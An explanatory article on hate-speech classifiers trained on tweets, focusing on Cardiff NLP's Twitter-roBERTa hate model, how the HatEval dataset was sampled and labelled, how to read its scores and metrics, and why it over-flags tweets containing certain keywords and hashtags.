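# Hate-speech classifiers trained on tweets: what they detect, how to read their scores, and where they fail

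## What these classifiers are and what they are used for

A hate speech classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, usually "hate" and "not hate". Many are small language models trained in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a very large amount of unlabelled text. During fine-tuning, it then trains on a few thousand examples, very often tweets, that people have labelled by hand.

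One well-known classifier is *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Hate Speech Detection*, a free model from Cardiff NLP, a research group at Cardiff University. Its description page includes example code that scores the message "Good night". The code replaces usernames with "@user" and links with "http", runs the model on the text, and scales the model's two outputs so that they add up to 1. The result is 0.9168 for "not-hate" and 0.0832 for "hate". The second number is the hate score. To turn it into a yes or no, the user picks a threshold, commonly 0.5, and counts every text that scores above it as hateful.

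The model has no third label for "cannot tell" or "outside the training data", so it gives every text two numbers that add up to 1, whether the text is a pasta recipe or a tweet abusing disabled people. The same page describes the model as "specialized to detect hate speech against women and immigrants", the two groups covered by its training. People often use it to detect hate in general, but the output doesn't show when a text falls outside that training.

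### Hate speech and offensive language

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. The United Nations' broad definition covers attacks and pejorative or discriminatory language about people "on the basis of who they are", including their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race or gender. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate in one day of Twitter posts, used this definition to select earlier datasets. "Immigrants are all thieves" is hate speech under the UN definition, though it contains no swear word. "That referee is a bloody idiot" is only offensive language, because it insults the referee with some profanity but doesn't attack them for belonging to a group.

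Swearing is therefore a poor guide to hate. Isaksen and Gambäck (2020) tested whether four classifiers built on BERT, the predecessor of the RoBERTa type of model Cardiff uses, could distinguish hateful tweets from offensive ones. On two sets of tweets labelled hateful, offensive or normal, the models badly confused hate with both of the other classes. Cardiff NLP has a separate model for each task. *TweetNLP* (Camacho-Collados, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) defines the hate task as detecting hatefulness towards women or immigrants, so a low hate score for the referee tweet is correct. Someone who wants to find insults of every kind needs the offensive-language model, whose task covers any form of offensive language.

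Definitions of hate speech differ from dataset to dataset. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 23 have no reported definition, 71 use a borrowed one, and 41 use one written by the dataset's creators. Among the reported definitions, 60% name the basis of the hate (an identity or a group membership) and only 36% refer to intent. Wang and colleagues doubt that a complete definition exists and would prefer that dataset creators state their assumptions. They also say that earlier definitions have overlooked antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often use coded language and contain no slurs.

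Platforms also set their own definitions of hate speech. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted 41 Facebook guidelines on hate speech as of November 2022, one of which bans offers of services to change a person's sexual orientation. An advertisement for such services may contain no hostile words, and annotators looking for abuse might well not mark it as hate. The "hate" in a classifier's output means whatever the annotators of one particular dataset marked as hate, which may not be what the user has in mind.

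### Why the training texts are so often tweets

Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 70 drew on Twitter (now X). Facebook came next with 15. Licensing explains much of the gap. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) reported that most platforms ruled out research on their posts without explicit consent, while Twitter let researchers collect them. Researchers used its API, an interface that let their programs request posts in bulk and search by keyword. Keyword search was useful because hate speech is rare. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% of online speech. At that rate, annotators who read 10,000 random posts would find perhaps 100 hateful ones. The makers of 73 of the 135 datasets used keywords to find more.

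Tweets are also short, so an annotator can read one in seconds and a small language model can process the whole text at once. But they lack context, which Camacho-Collados and colleagues list, along with slang and emoji, among the things that cause problems for software built on news or Wikipedia. To address this, they pretrained on Twitter text.

Datasets and classifiers also came from shared tasks, competitions in which organisers publish a labelled dataset and research teams try to predict the labels of a part held back for testing. In 2019, SemEval, a series of these competitions, ran one on offensive language and another on hate against women and immigrants. The second task's tweet dataset is called HatEval. New tasks appeared every year, each with its own rules. *TweetEval* (2020) combined seven kinds of tweet classification into one benchmark with a common way of scoring. The Cardiff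 hate model comes from that benchmark.

Twitter's terms let researchers publish the text of at most 10,000 tweets. For larger datasets, they could share only the tweets' identification numbers, and other teams had to fetch the text again. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* (2019) noted that many of the hateful tweets in published datasets disappeared because Twitter removed accounts that users had reported.

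Still, access from about 2010 was generous by later standards. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that was free and open to all users. In 2021 Twitter also gave qualified researchers free search of its full archive, with up to 10 million tweets a month. In 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, it ended free access. Mimizuka and colleagues report new prices ranging from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million, a tenth of the earlier free limit for academics. The cheaper plan later rose to $200 for 15,000 posts, according to NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that the company, now called X, replaced its flat rates with payment per use in April 2026. X caps the pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month.

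European law has since required X to reopen some of its data to researchers. The Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to give researchers public data for work on systemic risks to the EU. Access was hard to get at first. When Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed researchers, 15 respondents called X's application process problematic, more than for any other platform on the list, and four already had access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its failures on researchers' access (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to open its interface to one organisation, Democracy Reporting International, for research ahead of the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).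 In July the Commission announced a settlement that gives X until January 2027 to offer eligible researchers free access and drop its contractual ban on their scraping public posts (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*).

Bekavac and Palmieri welcome the plan but doubt that it goes far enough, because it doesn't define the "appropriate volumes" of data it promises. Their work on TikTok also suggests that access alone is not enough. They recorded what TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections, then requested the same posts through TikTok's research interface. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% had become inaccessible, often because they broke the platform's rules. If X's interface works the same way, hate-speech researchers will lose many of the posts they most need.

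Getting a new set of labelled tweets currently requires money or paperwork, which probably helps keep older models in use. The original Cardiff model was trained on unlabelled tweets from no later than August 2019.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test a classifier by running it on texts that people have already labelled and comparing its labels with theirs. In an invented example, human readers judged 20 of 100 tweets hateful, and a classifier flagged 25. The table, known as a confusion table, sorts the 100 tweets by the human label and the classifier's label.

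| | Classifier: hate | Classifier: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: hate | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Readers: not hate | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The 10 harmless tweets that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 5 hateful tweets that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Raising the threshold can only remove tweets from the flagged list, which usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

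F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the hate class this gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. The same formula works for the "not hate" class. Of the 75 tweets that the classifier labeled harmless, 70 were harmless (precision 0.93), and it correctly labeled 70 of the 80 harmless tweets (recall 0.875), so F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, which is 0.78 here.

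Macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy here. The classifier got 85 of 100 tweets right, but a program that never flags anything would get 80 right. That program's F1 for the hate class would be 0, and its macro-F1 would be only 0.44 because macro-F1 gives the small class as much weight as the large one.

Within each class, F1 gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, though few users would. In the example, someone who deletes every flagged post would delete posts by ten harmless people. Someone who only wants to know how common hate is would report 25% when the true figure is 20%, an error that would disappear if there were as many false negatives as false positives. Macro-F1 also depends on the test set, so a score of 0.78 on tweets about immigrants doesn't guarantee the same score on tweets attacking another group.

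### What people use them for

Moderation is the most familiar use. Zheng and colleagues quote a 2023 figure from Facebook, whose automatic moderator detected 95% of unwanted content before a user saw it. This figure doesn't measure recall, because recall requires a count of all hateful posts, and a log of removed posts leaves out those that neither the software nor any user caught.

A moderator also needs a classifier whose labels match the platform's rules on hate. Zheng and colleagues tested detectors from Google, OpenAI and Facebook, and a later hate model from Cardiff NLP, on 7,704 examples sorted by Facebook's guidelines. All four did better on the most severe material, such as violence, than on stereotyping. All but OpenAI's also often misclassified the harmless examples. The researchers chose many of these because they resembled hateful ones, so failure rates on ordinary posts should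 be lower.

Other users want to measure hate on a platform rather than remove it. One way is to search for keywords. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024) tracked hateful tweets around Musk's takeover of Twitter with 32 keywords chosen from a list of ethnic slurs. Such a search cannot find "Immigrants are all thieves", which contains no slur, but a classifier might. PsyPost's *New machine learning model finds hate tweeting mainly originates from right-leaning figures* describes a classifier used to measure hate in the tweets of public figures. Its developers trained it on several datasets at once and tested it on datasets they had left out of the training, where it beat other detectors in most cases. That is good evidence that it copes with unfamiliar definitions of hate. Comparing political camps also requires the classifier to err about equally often on the tweets of both. If it raises more false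 alarms on one side's vocabulary, part of the measured difference comes from the classifier.

It is hard to say how many people use the Cardiff models for such purposes. In 2022 Camacho-Collados and colleagues reported thousands of downloads a month for their Twitter models, but the most popular was a sentiment model, with over 15 million downloads in January of that year. The hate model's description page now recommends a newer version. Hugging Face, the site that hosts both, has listed the newer version with 4,290 downloads and, at another time, in Cardiff NLP's *Hate Speech Detection* collection, with 1,140. These numbers are modest, but a single download is enough to score millions of texts.

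The third use, screening the text that goes into other AI models or comes out of them, can multiply a classifier's reach in the same way. Researchers have run a hate classifier over the captions of a large image collection meant for training AI models, to estimate how much hate it contained. Hate speech researchers also screen text for their own datasets. Wang and colleagues found seven datasets whose creators had used an existing model's scores, in some cases those of Google's Perspective, to choose which texts to label. If only high-scoring texts were chosen, annotators never saw the hate that the first model could not recognise, so the next model could not learn it from their labels.

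## What the training tweets were labelled for

The Cardiff hate model learnt to identify hate from HatEval, the tweet dataset of the 2019 competition on hate against women and immigrants. *TweetEval* uses 9,000 of the dataset's tweets for training, 1,000 for checking progress during training and 2,970 for testing. The model's output therefore depends on how HatEval's organisers chose those tweets and what they told annotators to count as hate.

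### Where the tweets came from

Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*) collected tweets in three ways: they monitored the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the past tweets of people they had identified as haters, and filtered Twitter's stream for keywords. They don't report how many tweets each method supplied. The most frequent keywords in the English tweets are "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "b\*tch", "hoe" and "women". They chose a mix of neutral words, insults and partisan hashtags so that the data would include hate speech as well as tweets that were only offensive or only took a political side.

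Most of the tweets date from July to September 2018. The organisers released the English training set on 17 September, according to the competition's web page, CodaLab's *SemEval 2019 Task 5*, so most of its tweets about immigrants probably come from eleven weeks or less. Their topics reflect that short period, and many are about Donald Trump's border wall or the separation of migrant families at the US-Mexico border.

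The organisers took most of the training tweets about women from two earlier competitions on detecting misogyny. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* describes the data from one. That competition's organisers searched for insults, monitored public feminists and victims of Gamergate (a harassment campaign against women in video games), and downloaded the tweets of users who declared their hatred of women on their own profiles. Six experts then labelled the tweets, considering the target as well as the wording. A tweet calling the footballer Giorgio Chiellini a "b\*tch" is an example of a non-misogynous tweet, while a complaint that all girls turn out to be "b\*tches" is misogynous. Basile and colleagues don't say whether the older tweets kept these labels or were labelled again.

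### Who labelled them, and how far they agreed

For HatEval, untrained workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight answered up to three questions about each tweet:

- Is it hate speech against women or immigrants?
- If so, does it attack one person or a group?
- If so, is the author aggressive?

At least three workers judged each tweet, and the most common answer became the crowd's answer. The organisers then added the judgements of two experts. The final label was the majority of three votes, one from the crowd and one from each expert, so the crowd's answer mattered only when the experts disagreed.

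Basile and colleagues report an agreement figure of 0.83 for the English hate label, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure is the platform's "confidence" score, which combines agreement between workers with a rating of each worker's reliability. It covers only the crowd workers, and the paper doesn't report how often the two experts agreed with each other.

The confidence figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is high when hate is rare. About 10% of the tweets the organisers annotated were hateful. Two people who each marked a random tenth of these tweets as hateful would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly always because both had chosen "not hate".

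*RAFT* (2021), a benchmark that tests how well language models learn a task from 50 examples, gives a rough idea of how well people can reproduce the labels. It included the TweetEval hate task and measured human performance on it. Crowd workers received detailed guidelines and the same 50 labelled tweets. Five workers judged each of 100 further tweets, and their most common answer reached a macro-F1 of 0.722 against the official labels. The sample is small, and experts might do better. Still, workers who had the guidelines often disagreed with the official labels, so some of a classifier's "errors" on this dataset are probably defensible readings of the tweet.

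### From 10% hateful to 42%

HatEval has 19,600 tweets, of which 13,000 are in English and the rest in Spanish. The English part has 10,000 tweets for training and development, 5,000 for each target group, and a test set of 3,000, again split evenly. These are the shares that Basile and colleagues report for the English tweets:

| | Hateful | Of the hateful tweets: aimed at one person | Of the hateful tweets: aggressive |
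|---|---|---|---|
| Training, immigrants | 39.8% | 5.9% | 55.1% |
| Training, women | 44.4% | 64.9% | 30.1% |
| Test, immigrants | 42.0% | 3.3% | 59.8% |
| Test, women | 42.0% | 80.6% | 34.4% |

About 42% of the tweets overall are hateful because the organisers deliberately over-represented hateful tweets to make the two classes more even. If 10 of every 100 annotated tweets were hateful, reaching 42% without finding more hateful tweets would mean keeping all 10 and discarding about 76 of the other 90. Even the original 10% is not an estimate of how common hate was on Twitter, because the organisers had searched for hateful accounts and words.

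The table also shows that one label covers two kinds of hate. In HatEval, hate against immigrants is nearly always expressed in statements about a group, while hate against women is mostly abuse of one particular woman. Only around 120 of the 5,000 training and development tweets about immigrants are hateful attacks on an individual, so a model has few examples of such abuse to learn from. A researcher could use the second label to examine this, but TweetEval's hate task uses only the first, which is either 1 or 0.

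An earlier scheme kept more of these distinctions. Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues used it to annotate about 6,000 tweets for hate against immigrants, with separate categories for aggressiveness, offensiveness, irony and stereotype. HatEval's organisers simplified that scheme and merged it with the one for misogyny, so a sarcastic stereotype and a threat of violence can both get the same label, 1.

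### Hate against any other group gets the label "not hate"

Basile and colleagues open their paper with a broad definition of hate speech, which includes attacks based on race, sexual orientation and religion. The label is much narrower. *RAFT* restates the annotation guidelines, and for immigrants they set two conditions:

1. The main target must be immigrants or refugees, or a person attacked for being one.
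2. The message must spread or justify hatred or violence towards that target, or aim to dehumanise, hurt or intimidate it.

If either condition fails, the answer is no. The guidelines then list what doesn't count as hate speech "for our purposes", starting with "hate speech against other targets" and including offensive language, blasphemy and defamation. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review that compares the guidelines of several datasets, gives the same exclusions for HatEval. The rule for women is shorter but also excludes hatred of other targets, because a tweet must express hatred "towards women in particular".

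The invented tweet "Gay men are vermin. Throw them all out of this country." meets the second condition because it dehumanises its target and calls for expulsion. It fails the first because its target is neither women nor immigrants. An annotator who follows the guidelines must therefore label it 0 for hate speech. The questions about the target and about aggression apply only to hateful tweets, so the other two labels are also 0. A tweet about a charity helping refugees gets the same three labels, so the data don't show that the first tweet was hateful towards another group. If "Gay men" were replaced with "Refugees", the first label would be 1.

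Fine-tuning on such a tweet would be counterproductive for anyone who wants to find hate in general. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. For a tweet labelled 0, the penalty is usually −ln(1 − *s*), where *s* is the hate score. For the tweet about gay men, the penalty would be 2.30 at a score of 0.9 and 0.11 at a score of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the tweet's score down and tends to lower the scores of similar texts too.

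It is unclear how often this happened, because nobody labelled attacks on other groups as such. They are probably rare, since the organisers searched for words about women and immigrants and so had little chance of collecting abuse of disabled people or gay men. The dataset's page on Hugging Face displays about a hundred training tweets. Most of those labelled "non-hate" are news headlines, appeals on behalf of refugees, crude jokes or everyday chat, and hardly any attack another group. For most groups, the larger problem is likely to be that the training data contained no examples. The rule matters most where the same insult can be aimed at different targets, as with the footballer, because there the training data can directly teach a model that the insult is harmless when the target is not a woman.

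The category "immigrants" is also loosely defined. The guidelines mention people "perceived as different" because of their skin colour, origin, culture or language, which could describe many people who never migrated. One of the displayed training tweets uses a slur for a Jewish person alongside an insult for a refugee, and another attacks Muslims and demands new immigration laws. Both are labelled as hate. A model could learn some antisemitic or anti-Muslim vocabulary from such examples. It could also learn from tweets about refugees that "vermin" signals hate, and then flag a tweet that calls gay men vermin. A HatEval model will therefore probably catch some hate against other groups, but unevenly, and mostly when the wording resembles hate against its two training targets.

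The HatEval test set can't show how large the gap is, because it was labelled by the same rule. A high score for the invented tweet would count as an error. A user who wants to find hate against gay men needs test examples from another source.

### How the keywords became signs of hate

Searching by keyword fills a dataset with tweets that contain the keywords, and the organisers' rebalancing can then make those words look more hateful than they are. Suppose a search finds 1,000 tweets containing an insult, and 300 of them are hateful. If the organisers keep those 300 and randomly discard harmless tweets at the rate worked out above, about 110 of the 700 harmless ones remain. The hateful share of tweets containing the insult rises from 30% in the search results to 73% in the dataset.

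Ishmam (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women*, counted how often English tweets containing certain words were labelled hateful. In the training set, 78% of the tweets with "b\*tch" were labelled hateful, as were 98% of those with #BuildTheWall or #BuildThatWall. A program that checked only for these hashtags could therefore correctly label almost all the training tweets that contain them.

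The tweets on the Hugging Face page are consistent with these counts. Nine contain "b\*tch", and seven of those are labelled "hate", including a friendly wish for a girlfriend whose "resting b\*tch face" smiles only at you. Several others look like ordinary slang, and a classifier trained on such labels can wrongly flag dialect as hate.

Ishmam also showed a classifier using the shortcut. One test tweet asks people to make something go viral and ends with #buildthatwall. Annotators labelled it "not hate", but a simple classifier trained on HatEval gave it an 86% probability of being hateful. Removing the hashtag reduced that probability by 62%. Ishmam's classifier weighted short sequences of words, and a model like Cardiff's can use far more of the context. But training reinforces whatever predicts the labels, and when a hashtag does that correctly 98% of the time, there is little error left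 for the model to reduce by learning subtler cues.

The same words predict the label "hate" much less reliably in the test set, where only 35% of the tweets with the wall hashtags and 43% of those with "b\*tch" have that label. *TweetEval* attributes the weak test results on this task to a change of topics, because the organisers collected the training and test tweets at different times. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the wall hashtags made up 9% of all hashtags in the training set and 12% in the test set. The share of those tweets labelled "hate" fell. The annotators may have applied the rules differently, or the organisers may have selected the tweets differently, but the published counts don't show which.

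Researchers still work around this problem. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) used HatEval to study how classifiers adapt to a new dataset. For their main comparison, they avoided the official split because of the different labelling rates, and divided the original training tweets into new training and test portions. The two portions are consistent with each other, but treating the wall hashtag as proof of hate will also raise a model's score, so a high score on such a split is no evidence that the model has learnt to tell hate from politics.

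### Where opposition to immigration becomes hate

On paper, HatEval distinguishes support for harsh immigration policies from hatred of migrants. Under its guidelines, "Halve the number of visas and close the border" is not hate speech, because it argues for a policy and expresses no hatred of the people affected. "Migrants only come here to live off our taxes" is hate speech, even though it's politely worded, because the guidelines include references to an ethnicity or background as a competitor for government resources. They also include presenting a background as a threat to national security and linking origin to crime or laziness. "Deport everyone who is here illegally" is harder to classify. The guidelines don't mention deportation, so the annotator has to decide whether the tweet is calling for the law to be enforced or trying to intimidate people.

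The training labels often don't follow this line. Ten of the tweets on the Hugging Face page contain one of the wall hashtags, and all ten are labelled "hate". One only expresses hope that the president will build the wall before November 2020. Another insults Hillary Clinton and doesn't mention immigrants. In a third, the writer opposes the wall and complains that Congress ignores the many Americans who don't want it. None of the three meets the guidelines' two conditions.

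Two other tweets on the page come close to a controlled comparison, since both share news of a crime by an immigrant. The one labelled "non-hate" is about an Iraqi who shot a police officer and was never deported, and it carries hashtags supporting the police. The one labelled "hate" reports the arrest of a man wanted for murder in Mexico and begins with #buildthewall.

This matters to anyone who uses the Cardiff model to study political debate. If the model has learnt the pattern in these labels, it will give high scores to tweets by supporters of the wall, whether or not they mention immigrants, and to tweets by some opponents who use the same hashtag. Researchers comparing parties can check for this by removing the hashtags, scoring the tweets again and seeing how much of the difference remains.

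Better instructions can reduce the confusion, but they don't remove it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, applied a two-part definition much like HatEval's to German TikTok comments on the accounts of political parties. In a first trial they asked annotators one overall question, and agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.57 to 0.59 for the first question but only 0.43 to 0.49 for the second.

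Annotators more or less agreed on what a comment was about, but they agreed less on whether it was hostile. This depended heavily on the topic, with pairs of annotators agreeing on more than 90% of comments on clear-cut topics and 56% to 69% on contested ones. Hakimi and colleagues also told their annotators to count "deportation rhetoric" as a negative portrayal, which HatEval's guidelines leave to the annotator to decide. A classifier trained on their labels should therefore flag many calls for deportation, while one trained under a different rule could reasonably let them pass.

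## How the Twitter-roBERTa hate model is built and how it scores on its own test

The Cardiff model first learnt general English from books, news and web pages, then the English of Twitter from about 60 million unlabelled tweets. It was then trained to detect hate speech on 9,000 labelled HatEval tweets. *TweetEval* reports a macro-F1 of 0.523 on HatEval's own test tweets, which is poor, since labelling each tweet by coin toss would score about 0.50.

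### Tokens, layers and hidden words

The starting point is RoBERTa-base, an improved version of BERT. It came out of a replication study, *RoBERTa*, in which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT under different settings and concluded that it had been trained far too little.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rare word, a misspelling or an unusual insult into several tokens. It can encode any word or emoji because it can fall back on single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers. Each layer changes each token's numbers based on the other tokens in the text, so by the last layer the numbers for "wall" in "build the wall" differ from those for the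 same word in "paint the wall".

About 125 million adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what the layers do. At four bytes each, they should take up about 500 megabytes, which is consistent with the 499-megabyte weights file in Cardiff NLP's Hugging Face repository for the model, *twitter-roberta-base-hate*.

Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict words. The software picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces most of these with a "hidden" marker, swaps a tenth of them for random tokens and leaves another tenth unchanged. For each chosen token, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the original. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct token. Nobody has to label the text, because the original tokens are the correct answers. In "We will build the ___ and Mexico will pay", a model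 that gives "wall" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, while one that gives it 0.01 gets 4.61.

Most of RoBERTa's changes to this recipe are increases in scale. Liu and colleagues trained it on 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as was used for BERT. They also chose new tokens to hide each time a passage was repeated, which helped slightly if at all. Finally, they dropped BERT's second exercise, which was to predict whether two passages followed each other in the original text. That made RoBERTa a natural choice for tweets, because most tweets are a single sentence.

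### Sixty million tweets

The TweetEval team then continued the word-guessing training on tweets. They collected 60 million English tweets from Twitter's live stream between May 2018 and August 2019, leaving out any with links or fewer than three tokens to avoid spam and bots. The model's description page lists about 58 million, and Cardiff NLP doesn't explain the difference. Training took eight or nine days on eight graphics processors and cost an estimated $4,000.

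The tweets come to 3.6 gigabytes, about 2% of the text RoBERTa had already been trained on. Adding them still raised RoBERTa-base's average test score across the benchmark's seven tasks from 61.3 to 65.2 out of 100. A model trained from scratch on the tweets alone scored 61.0.

*HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of what such training changes. The paper describes continuing BERT's pretraining on nearly 1.5 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. Before this training, BERT's top guesses for the missing word in "Women are ___" were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". Afterwards, all three were insults to women's intelligence. The model had learnt what people in those communities tend to write, but the training included no labels marking sentences as hateful or harmless.

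The Cardiff model's tweets cover the months in which HatEval's organisers collected most of their data, so it had trained on tweets about the border wall and the separation of migrant families before it trained on any labelled ones. It probably also learned most of its slang at this stage. *TweetEval* suggests that RoBERTa had already learned some, because 38 gigabytes of its training text was "Reddit data". But Liu and colleagues describe that collection as web pages that Reddit users had linked to, rather than the users' own comments.

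Twitter-roBERTa uses RoBERTa's original tokenizer, which splits a HatEval tweet into 38.6 tokens on average, compared with 36.0 for a tokenizer built from tweets. This gap is the widest of any task in the benchmark, and the team attributed it to insults and other non-standard words. The larger number of tokens is a minor disadvantage, since a model can learn an insult as a sequence of tokens.

### Learning the label from 9,000 tweets

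To turn the word-guesser into a classifier, the team added an output layer that reduces the 768 numbers from the last layer to two, one for "hate" (*h*) and one for "not-hate" (*n*). The hate score depends only on the difference between them:

hate score = 1 / (1 + e^(*n* − *h*))

For "Good night", *n* was about 2.4 higher than *h*, which gives the score of 0.083 on the description page.

The new layer's weights start out random, so its scores are meaningless until fine-tuning. The software runs the labelled tweets through the model repeatedly and, after each small batch, adjusts all the weights, including those RoBERTa learnt from books and news, to lower the penalty. The model has about 14,000 weights for every training tweet, which is enough to memorise the examples instead of learning anything general from them.

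The usual protection is a validation set, here 1,000 tweets that the model doesn't train on. The team tried four learning rates, which set the size of each shift, from 0.001 down to 0.000001. They used early stopping, ending training when the validation score hadn't improved for five passes through the data. They ran each experiment three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and kept the learning rate that did best on the validation tweets.

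This protects against memorising individual tweets, but not against learning a shortcut that works equally well on the training and validation tweets, such as treating #buildthatwall as proof of hate.

One habit that the team did prevent is judging a tweet by the account it mentions, because they replaced all user names with a placeholder. Anyone who uses the model has to do the same, and the code on the description page is a little crude. It misses a user name after an opening bracket or a quotation mark, and a link that starts with "www". (*TweetEval* says that the team removed links from the data altogether, so the code may not match the training exactly.)

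Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-hate* (2020) went online on 12 November 2020, according to its commit history, and the repository still held the same weights more than four years later. A later update called "Add new hate model" changed only the description page, to recommend a newer model trained on 13 datasets and described in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023). A study that used the original model in 2021 and one that used it in 2024 therefore used the same classifier.

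### 0.778 on validation, 0.523 on test

*TweetEval* compares several classifiers on the hate task. These are their macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100 (77.8 and 52.3 for the Cardiff model). The RoBERTa scores are averages of three runs.

| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, using short sequences of words and letters | 0.731 | 0.367 |
| BLSTM, an older and smaller kind of neural network | 0.721 | 0.526 |
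| RoBERTa-base without tweets | 0.765 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa trained on tweets only | 0.743 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa-base with continued pretraining on tweets (the Cardiff model) | 0.778 | 0.523 |

Every classifier scores about 20 points or more lower on the test tweets than on the validation tweets. The Cardiff model is the best on the validation tweets but only equals the BLSTM on the test tweets. The support vector machine's 0.367 is the score a program would get if it never flagged anything.

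The same pretrained model did well on most of the benchmark's other tasks. On offensive language, it scored 0.772 on validation and 0.805 on test. The second-largest drop from validation to test, on irony, was about half the size of the drop on hate.

*TweetEval* also reports a best run of 0.555 for the Cardiff model, but three runs that average 0.523 with a standard deviation of 0.002 can't include one that high. Either there is a misprint or the best run used other settings. The description page doesn't give a test score or identify which run Cardiff NLP published, so the best available guess for the model that people download is a score between 0.52 and 0.56.

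The results of the 2019 competition were no better. Basile and colleagues received 69 submissions for the English hate task, with an average macro-F1 of 0.448. A coin toss would score 0.50, because flagging half of each class gives an F1 of 0.46 for hate and 0.54 for "not hate". About half the submissions failed to beat the organisers' simple word-based classifier, which scored 0.451. The three best submissions scored 0.651, 0.571 and 0.535.

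The winning team, Fermi, used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, then trained a support vector machine on those numbers. They didn't fine-tune a language model. Perhaps a single hashtag affects a fixed encoding of the whole sentence less than it affects a model whose weights can all adapt to it, but the organisers didn't test this.

In Spanish, the submissions averaged 0.682 and the best reached 0.730, although the Spanish training set was half the size of the English one. The definition of hate and the two target groups were the same in both languages, so the English data must be a major reason for the low English scores.

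### Nearly everything gets flagged

Basile and colleagues examined the 569 test tweets that the three best English systems all got wrong, and 507 of them (89.1%) were false positives. In one false positive, the writer's mother shows off her new shoes on a video call and jokingly calls herself a "b\*tch", and the writer adds "i love her". In one of the 62 false negatives, the writer claims that nobody in detention centres is innocent and ends with #SendThemBack. The Spanish systems' shared errors were also mostly false positives, but the share was smaller (76.1%).

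The organisers labelled 1,260 tweets in the English test as hateful and 1,740 as not hateful. A hypothetical classifier that found 95% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 80% of the others would have a macro-F1 near 0.5 because of its over-flagging.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,197 | 63 | 1,260 |
| Other | 1,392 | 348 | 1,740 |
| Total | 2,589 | 411 | 3,000 |

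For "hate", precision is 0.46 (1,197 of the 2,589 tweets given that label are correct) and recall is 0.95, so F1 is 0.62. For "not hate", precision is 0.85 (348 of 411), but recall is 0.20, so F1 is 0.32. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.47. The classifier labels 1,545 of the 3,000 tweets correctly, an accuracy of about 52%.

Real classifiers come very close to this. Cardiff NLP's *cardiffnlp/roberta-base-hate* is a sister model, also fine-tuned on HatEval but without the 60 million tweets. Its page gives an accuracy of 0.5131 and a macro-F1 of 0.4634 on the 2,970 test tweets in the benchmark. It's possible to work backwards from those two numbers. They fit a classifier that got 1,214 hateful and 310 harmless tweets right. Caselli and colleagues count 1,252 hateful tweets in the released test set, so this model found 97% of the hate and flagged 82% of the harmless tweets.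 (The reverse, 310 hateful and 1,214 harmless, fits the arithmetic too. But such a model would miss three quarters of the hate, and the published error analyses found the opposite problem.)

*TweetEval* gives no accuracy for the model trained on the extra tweets, so the same calculation isn't possible. If that model also found 97% of the hateful tweets, a macro-F1 of 0.523 would mean it flagged about 75% of the harmless tweets.

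In *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models*, Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020) trained a small neural network on HatEval and identified the words behind most of its false positives. The network had a recall of 94% and a precision of 43%, with 1,564 false positives among 2,971 test tweets. Of those false positives, 80% contained "b\*tch", "illegal aliens", "make America great again" or a call to build the wall. Tweets with "illegal aliens" were labelled "hate" 89% of the time in the training and validation sets but only 33% of the time in the test set. For "MAGA", the share fell from 88% to 29%.

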